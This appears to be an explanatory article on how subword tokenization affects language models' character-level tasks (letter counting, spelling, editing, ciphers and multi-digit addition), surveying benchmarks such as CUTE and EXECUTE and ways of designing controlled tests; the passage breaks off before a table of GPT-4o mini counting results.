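# Letter Counting, Spelling and Other Character-Level Failures of Language Models That Read Subword Tokens

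## What a language model receives instead of letters

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing what is likely to come next. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write essays and working programs this way, yet for years they made elementary mistakes about the letters in words. They miscounted the r's in "strawberry", put letters in the wrong place and failed to spell words backwards. These tasks are called character-level because their answers depend on the individual letters of a string.

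Most explanations of these failures start from the form in which text reaches the network. Before the model runs, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts the text into chunks (tokens) and replaces each one with a number. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and the network receives only the numbers. Judging whether this accounts for the failures, and whether later repairs removed them or only worked around them, requires an exact account of what the network receives.

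### One question as the model receives it

Suppose someone types "How many R's are in strawberry?" to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the eight numbers that the network then receives:

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| "How" | 5299 |
| " many" | 1991 |
| " R" | 460 |
| "'s" | 885 |
| " are" | 553 |
| " in" | 306 |
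| " strawberry" | 101830 |
| "?" | 30 |

The space before a word is part of the word's token. A chat product also adds a few tokens around the question to mark whose turn it is, but they don't matter here. The model receives "r" as 460 and "strawberry" as 101830, and the number of r's, 3, can't be calculated from those two numbers alone.

### A small vocabulary built by hand

The list of permitted chunks is usually built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression algorithm that Philip Gage published in 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation systems, which could not handle words outside their fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000. Their procedure starts with single characters. It counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again.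 The number of merges is the only setting to choose.

An example in Hugging Face's online course page *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a text with only five different words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u+g appears in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", for a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 occurrences. This is the highest count of any pair, so the algorithm merges it first.

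| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | hug, p·ug, pun, b·un, hug·s |

The course page stops after the third merge and leaves the fourth as an exercise. The vocabulary now has eleven entries, numbered here from 0 in the order they arose: b is 0, g is 1, h is 2, n is 3, p is 4, s is 5, u is 6, "ug" is 7, "un" is 8, "hug" is 9 and "pun" is 10.

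To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug", which never occurred in the text it learned from, becomes b·ug, or 0, 7. "Unhug" becomes un·hug, or 8, 9, and "hugs" becomes hug·s, or 9, 5. A model asked how many g's are in "hugs" therefore receives 9, 5. The letter g has its own number, 1, but that number is missing from the input because the first merge combined g into "ug" and the third combined "ug" into "hug".

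Real vocabularies differ from the toy tokenizer's mainly in size. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. Real tokenizers also start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of letters. This lets them encode any text, including emoji, whereas the toy tokenizer has no entry for the m in "mug". The merges depend on frequency, not on grammar or syllables. The tutorial *Tokenization* shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable", but keeps it whole when a space comes before it.

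### How real tokenizers cut "strawberry"

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo use a tokenizer called cl100k_base, which splits "strawberry", with no leading space, into "str", "aw" and "berry", which are tokens 496, 675 and 15717. The letter r on its own is token 81.

GPT-4o uses a later tokenizer, o200k_base, which encodes " strawberry" with its leading space as the single token 101830. Without the space, the word takes three tokens, and in capitals with a space it takes four. So the common claim that the model receives "strawberry" in three pieces is true for only some prompts. The word has a space before it in the middle of an ordinary sentence, but not at the start of a line or straight after a quotation mark, where the tokenizer may split it differently. Anyone comparing two sets of test results should check this first, because the testers may have given the model different inputs.

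Published token splits of "strawberry" are not always reliable. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a paper on a modified model architecture, gives "st", "raw", "berry" as the typical split but does not say for which tokenizer. Another split, published for GPT-4o, is "str", "raw", "berry", which cannot be right for any tokenizer because the pieces have eleven letters in total and the word has ten.

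It takes a minute to check. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about OpenAI's tokenizers in 2023, points to tiktoken, the company's own Python library for the purpose. These lines print the pieces for three versions of the word:

```python
import tiktoken

enc = tiktoken.get_encoding("cl100k_base")   # or "o200k_base"
for text in ["strawberry", " strawberry", "Strawberry"]:
    print([enc.decode([t]) for t in enc.encode(text)])
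```

The result holds for that tokenizer only. The string "riedenheit" is one token for GPT-4o but, according to the author of the LessWrong essay, three for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer word shows how much the cuts and the numbers both drift within one company's products. All three of OpenAI's tokenizers below begin "antidisestablishmentarianism" with "ant" and "idis" and end it with "arian" and "ism", but they disagree about the middle, and they give "ant" three unrelated numbers:

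| Tokenizer | The middle of the word | Number for "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base (GPT-2) | establishment | 415 |
| cl100k_base (GPT-4) | establish·ment | 519 |
| o200k_base (GPT-4o) | est·ablishment | 493 |

### From the number to the next token

The network first looks the number up in an embedding table. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains that this table has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows. Each row is a list of numbers called the token embedding, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. For token 101830, the network fetches row 101830 and works with that row from then on.

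The eight rows for the strawberry question then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier rows to each row, and another step then transforms each row separately. After the last layer, the network uses the final row to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

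Three terms from this process come up constantly in research on spelling.

- A forward pass is one run of the network, from the token numbers at the input to the probabilities for the next token. It has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another is fixed too.
- A hidden state is the list of numbers at one token's position after a given layer. It starts out as the token's embedding, and each layer changes it in the light of the earlier positions.
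- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's last letter, from hidden states or embeddings. If it succeeds on words it was not trained on, the numbers carry that information, though the model itself may make no use of it.

A model that replies to the strawberry question with only "3" is answering directly, without writing any reasoning first. Any information the network has about the r's must then move from the position of " strawberry" to the final position within a single forward pass.

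### What the number leaves out

The number 101830 only selects a row of the embedding table. If an engineer renumbered the vocabulary at random and moved the rows of the embedding table and output layer to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the number holds no information about letters. The tokenizer's files record which characters each token stands for, but the network never receives those files. A model can learn a token's letters only from training, and models do learn some of this information.

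Karpathy and Turgutlu attribute the failures to spell words and reverse strings to tokenization, without qualification. The argument so far does not quite support that. An early version of the LessWrong essay made a similarly strong claim, that GPT-4o could answer only by memorizing that token 101830 has three R's. The author later withdrew this as too strong, since a model could memorize other things that lead to the right answer, such as the spelling. The essay now claims only that the model cannot count the characters in its input. A commenter objected that a person who hears the word "strawberry" has no letters in front of them either, but can still say how many r's it has because they know how to spell it and how to count. That seems right. The missing letters make the task depend on memory, and a wrong answer means that the model also lacks the memory or fails to use it.

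### Why developers accept this

Feeding the model single characters or bytes would give it the letters, but would also make its input much longer. Attention relates every position to the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. *Chapter 42*, the tokenizer chapter of a university course, uses the example of a document of 1,000 words, or about 5,000 characters. One token per character requires 5,000², or 25 million, attention operations in each layer, while one token per word requires 1 million. The chapter describes this as a 25-fold saving in computation on every forward pass. That overstates the saving, because the rest of the work in each layer grows only in proportion to length and so shrinks about 5-fold. Over a training run on trillions of tokens, a reduction by either factor saves a great deal of money.

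Longer sequences also use up more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens holds about 4,000 characters at the LessWrong essay's average of four characters per token, but only 1,024 at one character per token. Sennrich and colleagues raised a related concern in 2015, that a longer sequence increases the distance over which a network must carry information.

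Whole words would make the shortest sequences, but no vocabulary can hold every inflected form, name and misspelling. In a sample of 100 rare words from their German training data, Sennrich and colleagues found 56 compounds and 21 names, most of which a system can translate from smaller parts. Subword tokenization is a compromise that splits text into pieces usually longer than a letter and no longer than a word. It has worked well because few of the things people ask of a language model depend on individual letters. Byte-level models, which receive every byte separately, need another way to reduce the computation that longer sequences require.

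### The strawberry question in 2024

What follows is history, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in it.

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread on social media in the summer of 2024. A blog post of 10 August, *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), reproduces an early exchange from Mastodon. ChatGPT answered that the word had two r's and that it was sure. When asked about each half separately, it counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry" and gave the total as three, but still answered that the whole word had only two. The blogger got the same first answer from GPT-4o and complained that a slightly different question easily produced the right one.

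By the end of the month, the press had covered it. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, collected the screenshots along with articles from TechCrunch and Inc. One reader reported correct answers for "raspberry" and "loganberry". Another first got "one" from GPT-3.5, then got it to raise its count one r at a time to seven.

The timing helped, because rumors were circulating about an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry. That project became o1, a model trained to write out reasoning before it answers. Johnson and Hyland-Wood (2024), in *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, say that OpenAI chose the name on purpose. But Noam Brown of OpenAI, who was in a position to know, said in a remark reproduced by Willison that the company had picked a random word and the match was a coincidence. Johnson and Hyland-Wood also tried the question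 and report that most models answered two, while o1-preview, the first public version of o1, answered three after about 22 seconds.

Other models gave inconsistent answers for the rest of the year. In late September, Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024) reported that GPT-4o still counted two r's in "strawberry". The post also quotes a reply, which it acknowledges may be fake, that correctly places the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 but gives the total as two. In December, Language Log's *AI counting again* (2024) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental Advanced answered two, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and xAI's Grok 2 answered correctly.

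The most informative of these posts is Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (5 December 2024), which takes its title from a fictional, satirical account of OpenAI that it quotes at length. By then, ChatGPT answered correctly when asked for "instances of the letter R" in "strawberry", but a commenter found that "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still produced "two". The author then asked GPT-4o for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. The model listed counts word by word, many of them wrong, and gave a total of 56. Its counts added up to 55, and the correct total is 50. When the author asked again, the model answered 50 and included a working line of Python code to do the count.

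Commenters suspected that OpenAI had added a special answer for "strawberry", though the linguist Mark Liberman replied that GPT-4o now seemed to count letters correctly in other single words. A commenter on the LessWrong essay reported that Claude had improved on "strawberry" but not on the same question about other words, and guessed that the question had been repeated so often online that the answer had got into the training data. Nobody outside the companies could confirm either suspicion, but the second is hard to rule out for any model trained since, so "strawberry" is a poor test word.

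## Choosing what to test: spelling, counting, locating, reversing, editing and calculating

The strawberry question tests only counting, but a tester can ask a model to do about ten different things with the letters of a word. The choice matters because the same model can score above 99% on one task and below 15% on another.

### Ten operations on one word

"Parallel" is a good test word. It is common, so a tokenizer will probably keep it as a single token in the middle of a sentence, and it has both a repeated letter and a doubled one. Its eight letters are p, a, r, a, l, l, e, l. The wrong answers below are invented, but each would result from a specific mistake.

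| Operation | Request | Correct answer | Plausible wrong answer | The slip behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell "parallel" with spaces | p a r a l l e l | p a r a l e l | Drops half of the doubled letter |
| Joining (inverse spelling) | Write "p a r a l e l" without spaces | paralel | parallel | Restores the familiar word |
| Containing | Is there an i in "parallel"? | no | yes | A guess, and half of such guesses are right |
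| Counting | How many l's? | 3 | 2 | Counts the double l once |
| Locating | At which position is the e? | 7 | 6 | The double l takes up one place |
| Reversing | Write it backwards | lellarap | lelarap | Drops half of the doubled letter |
| Inserting | Add x after every l | paralxlxelx | parallxelx | Treats the double l as one unit |
| Deleting | Delete every l | parae | parael | Stops after the double l |
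| Replacing | Replace every a with o | porollel | porallel | Changes only the first a |
| Swapping | Swap p and r | rapallel | rarallel | Writes r for p but leaves the old r |

A tester can miss a spelling error by asking only questions whose answers it doesn't change. A model that had learned "parallel" as "paralel" would fail to spell the word, count the l's, locate the e or reverse the letters. But it would still delete every l correctly, count two a's and place the r third.

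The operations also differ in what they require. To say whether a letter occurs, a model needs only the set of letters in the word. Counting also requires the number of repeats, but not the order of the letters, which the model needs for locating and reversing. Editing also requires the model to write a string like "paralxlxelx", which it has almost certainly never seen, even though its training favors real words.

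*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) breaks twelve practical tasks down into basic operations of this kind. Masking the digits of a credit card number, for example, requires a model to locate characters, replace them and keep track of how long each token is. Six of the tasks involve locating a character. Only three involve counting, and all three (aligning tables, reading maps and reading a board game) also involve locating.

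### CUTE: models that can spell a word but not edit it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) is a benchmark of fourteen tasks that measthe how much information models have about the letters in their tokens. Two tasks are spelling out a word and joining letters into a word. Two more involve choosing which of two words is closer to a third, one by spelling and the other by meaning. The other ten cover five operations (checking whether something is present, inserting, deleting, replacing and swapping), each in a letter version and a word version. For insertion, the letter version might involve adding a b after every e in "there", which gives "thebreb", and the word version might involve adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue". A model that succeeds on the word version but fails on the letter version can evidently follow the instruction.

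The letter tasks use the 1,000 most frequent English words of three letters or more, most of which are single tokens. The word tasks use sentences of three to ten words from simple children's stories. Every prompt gives four solved examples and ends with an opening quotation mark to encourage a direct answer. The scoring is strict about format, so "H-E-L-L-O" counts as wrong where the examples have "h e l l o". Guessing would score 50% on the containing and similarity tasks and about zero on the rest.

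Edman and colleagues tested thirteen openly available models with 7 to 132 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Command-R+. Nearly all could spell out words and join letters into words, but they did much worse when asked whether a word contained a letter. Most did no better than chance at judging which words were spelled alike, though nearly all chose the word closer in meaning 76% to 93% of the time. The largest gap between editing words and editing letters was 72.8 percentage points, for insertion by Command-R+. Larger models did better, but vocabulary size made no clear difference.

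The same team later published exact scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), *EXECUTE*:

| CUTE task, in English | With letters | With words |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 99.8% | – |
| Joining | 98.4% | – |
| Containing | 67.1% | 86.8% |
| Deleting | 56.6% | 83.7% |
| Replacing | 34.4% | 90.4% |
| Swapping | 6.1% | 63.7% |
| Inserting | 4.2% | 62.0% |

A model that spelled 998 words in 1,000 correctly could insert a letter correctly in only 42. The spelling score may overstate how well the model knows the letters, so these results don't establish that it knows them but can't use them. Edman and colleagues know of no spelling tasks in the training data, but they suspect that models do well because spelling resembles something in that data. The test words are also very common, which makes the whole benchmark rather easy.

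Edman and colleagues also repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers split these into pieces averaging 1.6 characters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except joining letters, where they sometimes produced a real word instead, such as "conquer" from "c q n r w".

CUTE has no counting, locating or reversing tasks, so a model may do well on it and still fail the strawberry test, or the reverse.

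### EXECUTE: the same tasks in other languages

EXECUTE drops the two similarity tasks and extends the others to eight languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. Edman and colleagues ran it on eleven models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The difficulty depended on how each language's writing is divided into tokens. In the test, an English token holds about three characters on average, and a Chinese token holds 1.2. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B inserted a letter correctly in 15.9% of the English items and a word in 97.6%. In Chinese, it inserted characters correctly in 95.4% of items but words in only 53.4%. The models also did poorly at breaking Chinese characters into their components, with the best model answering correctly 16.4% of the time.

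The oddest result was that Llama 3.3 70B averaged 96.4% in Amharic and 75.2% in English, even though Amharic had the least training data of the eight languages and tokenizers split most of its characters into single bytes. To find out why, Edman and colleagues gave the same model two altered versions of English. One replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character, and the other kept the Latin letters but supplied them byte by byte.

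| Llama 3.3 70B, letter tasks | Ordinary English | English in Amharic characters | English byte by byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 99.5% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Joining | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Containing | 75.7% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Deleting | 67.5% | 98.9% | 78.8% |
| Replacing | 51.4% | 95.5% | 61.5% |
| Swapping | 12.7% | 98.3% | 29.0% |
| Inserting | 13.5% | 98.6% | 20.9% |

The middle column shows that Llama 3.3 can insert and swap almost perfectly when the symbols are separate and the words are unfamiliar, so its low scores on ordinary English can't be due to failing to understand the instructions. The last column is harder to interpret because the model had rarely seen English byte by byte in training, and some of its output broke down into strings of repeated characters. Separating the letters helped with the five harder tasks, but far less than separating them and also making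 the words unrecognizable.

Edman and colleagues conclude that the less proficient a model is in a language, the better it does on these tasks, because it is less likely to write a real word. This fits the Llama and Gemma models but not some of the others. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 41.9% in Amharic and 62.1% in English, so low proficiency in a language is not enough by itself to raise a model's score.

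### Scores from newer models

The models in those two tests are all outdated now, and none had a thinking mode. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model of the same generation, did better on every CUTE task but was still weak at inserting and swapping. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small subword models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters that averaged 70% to 81% on CUTE, while their byte-level counterparts exceeded 99%. The subword models' averages could still include very low scores on insertion.

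The SubTokenTest results are more informative for models that write out reasoning, though the tasks are longer and more practical than CUTE's. The table gives exact-match scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Newer models have since overtaken both.

| SubTokenTest task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a text out as a log of keystrokes | 90% | 99% |
| Rebuilding a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 100% |
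| Converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32% | 97% |
| Restoring text with look-alike characters | 79% | 91% |
| Masking sensitive numbers | 59% | 98% |
| Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25% | 40% |

The first two rows show the same pattern as CUTE. GPT-4 could break a text into keystrokes but never assembled a text from keystrokes, while GPT-5 did both. Two years of general improvement separate these models, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from written reasoning. Comparing one model at different reasoning settings is cleaner. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 14% on the ciphers at the low setting and 38% at the high one. Ciphers were still GPT-5's weakest task of the six by a wide margin.

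### Shifting letters along the alphabet

A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. If the letters are numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, a letter x becomes (x + s) mod 26, where s is the shift and "mod 26" wraps the count from z back to a. With a shift of 3, "parallel" becomes "sdudooho". To encode the word, a model has to spell it and then do a small calculation for each letter. To decode "sdudooho", it has to shift each letter back and join the results into a word.

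A model can also get the right answer without calculating, if it has seen a particular shift often enough to learn which letter stands for which. Early models seem to have relied on this. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts and found appreciable accuracy only at 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with an ordinary prompt but averaged 32% when prompted to work through the letters one at a time.

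Models also tend to produce real words when decoding ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces an answer in which GPT-4o decodes "udnler coptzh", with a shift of 3, as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", which is not a word. The model instead wrote an English word that starts with the same two letters. If the hidden message had been ordinary English, the same tendency might have produced the correct answer.

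Length is another reason for low cipher scores. Exact match gives no credit for a long message with one wrong letter, so Hou and colleagues also report a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed ÷ length of the longer string)

An edit is one inserted, deleted or replaced character. A single wrong letter in "sdudooho" gives a similarity of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. GPT-5's average similarity on the ciphers was 0.96, or one edit in every 25 characters, although only 40% of its answers were completely right. It had mostly learned the operation but couldn't apply it consistently without making mistakes. A tester who sees only the 40% might think it couldn't do ciphers at all.

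### Adding numbers whose digits come in groups

Digits cause a similar problem, because many tokenizers group them. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts a long number into threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. People group from the right, as in 1,234,567, and a tokenizer that did the same would produce 1|234|567. The difference shows up in an addition:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
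|---|---|---|
| First number | 123 \| 456 \| 7 | 1 \| 234 \| 567 |
| Second number | 910 \| 020 \| 0 | 9 \| 100 \| 200 |
| Sum | 103 \| 347 \| 67 | 10 \| 334 \| 767 |

On the right, each group in the sum is the total of the two groups above it: 567 + 200 = 767, 234 + 100 = 334 and 1 + 9 = 10. On the left, the first two groups add up to 1033, which is one digit too long for a token. The model has to write 103 and move the last 3 to the start of the next token, where it is followed by the 47 from 456 + 020 = 476. The 6 from 476 then moves to the start of the last token in the same way. The digits shift only because the sum has one digit more than the numbers added. If the second number were 2100200, the sum would be 333|476|7 and the groups would line up.

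In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured the effect on OpenAI's 2023 models. They tested 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in each prompt. They put commas into the numbers to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Periods, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Extra tokens alone didn't help, and neither did separators that grouped the digits from the left.

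On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 with left grouping answered about 94% correctly when the sum was as long as one of the numbers added, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. In nearly all of those failures, the first three digits were right and the model got the fourth wrong, which is the digit that has to move from the first token to the second. Singh and Strouse don't claim to know what algorithm the model uses, but guessing is unlikely to produce such a regular error. The number of ordinary carries in a problem made little difference.

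GPT-3.5 recovered almost all the lost accuracy when asked to copy the problem with commas added to the numbers before answering, but not when asked only to write the answer with commas. So how the digits were grouped mattered in the input as well as the output.

A recent experiment suggests that output tokenization matters more than input tokenization. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small networks from scratch on three-digit addition, using either whole numbers or single digits as tokens for the input, and likewise for the output.

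| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Their explanation is that a network writing 578 as one token must compute all three digits in a single forward pass, while a network writing 5, 7 and 8 separately computes one at a time. The training runs support this, since the networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably and the others did not. Probes also support it, because before the first digit of the answer they could recover only that digit from the networks that wrote single digits, but all three from those that wrote whole numbers. The accuracies in the table, which come from the five best saved versions of each network, support the explanation less clearly, because accuracy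 on whole-number answers rose to 98.9% when the problem was written in single digits.

The experiment covers only addition, but if the same reasoning holds for letters, it would help explain the CUTE results. A model that writes "p a r a l l e l" produces one letter per pass, whereas one that writes "paralxlxelx" may have to get several letters right at once.

Developers still disagree about how to split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's latest open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Arcee chose groups of three digits, counted from the right, for its Trinity Large model and cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the first version of this rule took minutes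 to process some documents with very long strings of digits, so Arcee replaced it with three simpler steps.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of measures for comparing tokenizers, scores grouping from the right by comparing where a tokenizer cuts a number with where the commas would go. In 1234567, the commas go after the first and fourth digits. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left cuts after the third and sixth, so it scores 0, but in a six-digit number its cuts match the commas and it scores 1. A tokenizer that splits a number into single digits scores only 0.5 on 1234567 because of the extra cuts, even though they cause no misalignment in addition. The score only describes where a tokenizer cuts, so it shouldn't replace a test of arithmetic.

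### What to put in a short test

Counting is a poor test by itself because a model can too easily get the right answer for the wrong reason. Three of the five different letters in "parallel" occur once, so a model that always answered "1" would be right about three of them. The answer is a single digit, so the model never has to write an unfamiliar string, and it can count correctly without knowing the order of the letters. Models also tend to be worse at locating a letter than at counting one.

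A better short test applies several operations to the same twenty or thirty words. The words should include some with doubled letters and exclude "strawberry".

- Spell the word with spaces. A model that fails here probably lacks the letters, while one that succeeds here and fails elsewhere has trouble using them.
- Give the position of a letter that comes after a doubled letter.
- Write the word backwards.
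- Insert a letter after every occurrence of another.
- Swap two letters that each occur only once. CUTE has the same restriction, because a request to swap the e and the g in "engineering" has no single right answer.
- Insert or swap whole words in a short sentence, as a check that the model understands the instruction.

If there is room for only two letter tasks, spelling and insertion are the ones to keep, because their scores were furthest apart in CUTE. Deletion and yes-or-no questions can be dropped first. Counting is worth including if users will ask for counts, with equal numbers of questions where the letter occurs zero, one, two and three times.

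Ciphers and sums belong in the test only if the model will have to handle codes or long numbers. A cipher test should use a shift other than 1, 3 or 13 and a meaningless message. An addition test should include pairs of seven-digit numbers with an eight-digit sum, written both with and without commas. Noting how the tokenizer groups digits also helps. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about a tenth reported this, while 69% compared models that group digits differently without mentioning the difference.

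One run may not be enough to rank two models. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran the same general tests on current models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking.

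## Finding out whether the tokenizer is to blame

When a model miscounts the l's in "parallel", the cause may be the tokenizer, but the model may also be bad at counting or have trouble with long or rare words. These causes tend to occur together, because a tokenizer usually keeps short, common words whole and splits long, rare ones. Researchers have tried to separate them in several ways and have reached opposite conclusions.

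Tokenization doesn't make counting impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle learn how many r's each token contains and add them up. Only experiments can show whether a trained model does this. Boman sets out the controls such experiments would need but has no results yet.

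### What to hold fixed and what to vary

| Property | The problem if it varies freely | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer words are harder and also take more tokens | Compare words of equal length |
| True count | Always answering "1" scores well if most answers are 1 | Use each count equally often |
| Word frequency | Common words are more often single tokens, and their spelling may be better known | Match frequencies and add random strings |
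| Letter asked about | Models count some letters better than others | Use the same letters in every group |
| Token split | This is the property under test | Vary it, and record the tokens of the exact prompt |

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) controls for the true count by making 1, 2 and 3 equally common answers to its 10,000 counting questions, so a model that always answers "1" scores only 33%.

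A less obvious shortcut is to guess from word length alone, which can beat chance because long words contain more repeated letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) includes counting questions chosen so that such shortcuts give no information about the answer. It also calculates a floor, the best score that simple predictors reach from facts such as the word's length and its set of letters, and a score below that floor is no evidence that a model can count.

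Random strings remove the effect of familiar words, but tokenizers cut them into shorter pieces than they cut words. A difference in performance between words and random strings therefore has at least two possible explanations. Boman recommends using both kinds of string and testing every item in every condition.

Suppose a tester asks about 200 words twice, once as usual and once with the letters separated. The model gets 30 words right only when the letters are separated and 10 right only when they aren't. The other 160 come out the same both ways and say nothing about the difference. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, uses only the 40 that changed:

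(|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 361 ÷ 40 = 9.0

If separating the letters made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate fell by 10 percentage points (20 words in 200). Boman calls such a difference the model's sensitivity to the change. The difference doesn't prove that the tokenizer is the only cause, because changing the input also changes everything the network computes afterwards.

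### Errors on repeated letters

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) looked for properties shared by miscounted words. They drew 10,000 words at random from a list of about 333,000 and gave them to eight models. They asked only for the count of each letter in the word, and marked the word as failed if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%.

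The table gives the Spearman correlation between each property and errors. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that errors neither rise nor fall steadily with the property. The second column gives each property's value for the paper's example, "unbelievable", which the paper splits into "un", "bel" and "ievable".

| Property of the word | "unbelievable" | Eight models | GPT-4o |
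|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | – | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | – | −0.15 to −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Number of letters | 12 | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Letters minus different letters | 4 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Number of tokens | 3 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
| The same difference, for letters found in more than one token | 4 | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.44 |

Repeated letters were the best predictor of errors. The models seldom listed a letter that wasn't in the word and were usually right about letters that occurred once. They were wrong much more often about letters that occurred twice or more, and most of those errors were undercounts.

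Fu and colleagues then compared error rates for letters that occur exactly twice, with both copies either in one token or split between two tokens. They found similar rates and concluded that the main problem is counting and that tokenization plays no fundamental role.

The results don't justify that conclusion. In both cases, the letters are inside longer tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the model receives them separately. A model that knew which letters a word contains, but not how often, could answer "1" every time. It would be right about single letters and wrong about repeated ones, however the tokenizer split the word. Fu and colleagues suggest that models may favor 0 and 1 because most letters appear either once or not at all in a word.

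The weak correlation with the number of tokens is also hard to interpret. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, which makes them harder. But among words of equal length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens, which should make them easier if the problem is that tokens hide their letters. The two effects could largely cancel out. Some of the token counts may also be wrong, because a space before a word can change how the tokenizer splits it.

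Scoring a word as correct only when every letter's count is right exaggerates the effect of word length. If a model got each letter's count right 95% of the time, independently, it would get every count right for 81% of words with four different letters but only 60% of words with ten.

The finding on word frequency is more useful because it suggests that rarity alone doesn't explain the errors. But a random sample from such a long list contains mostly rare words, so the finding is weaker evidence about the common words people usually ask about.

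### Separating the letters

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, changed the token split instead of comparing different words. They generated 1,000 random strings of a's and b's in each of three length ranges and wrote every string in four ways. The string "abba" would appear as:

- plain: abba
- with spaces: a b b a
- with commas: a, b, b, a
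- with quotation marks and commas: "a", "b", "b", "a"

A tokenizer typically groups two to four letters of the plain string into one token. Adding spaces or commas between the letters puts them in different tokens, but a letter may still share a token with its separator. In the last version, each letter has its own token.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini counted the letters either by answering directly or by following a prompt to write a running count at each step. The table gives its accuracy at counting a's.

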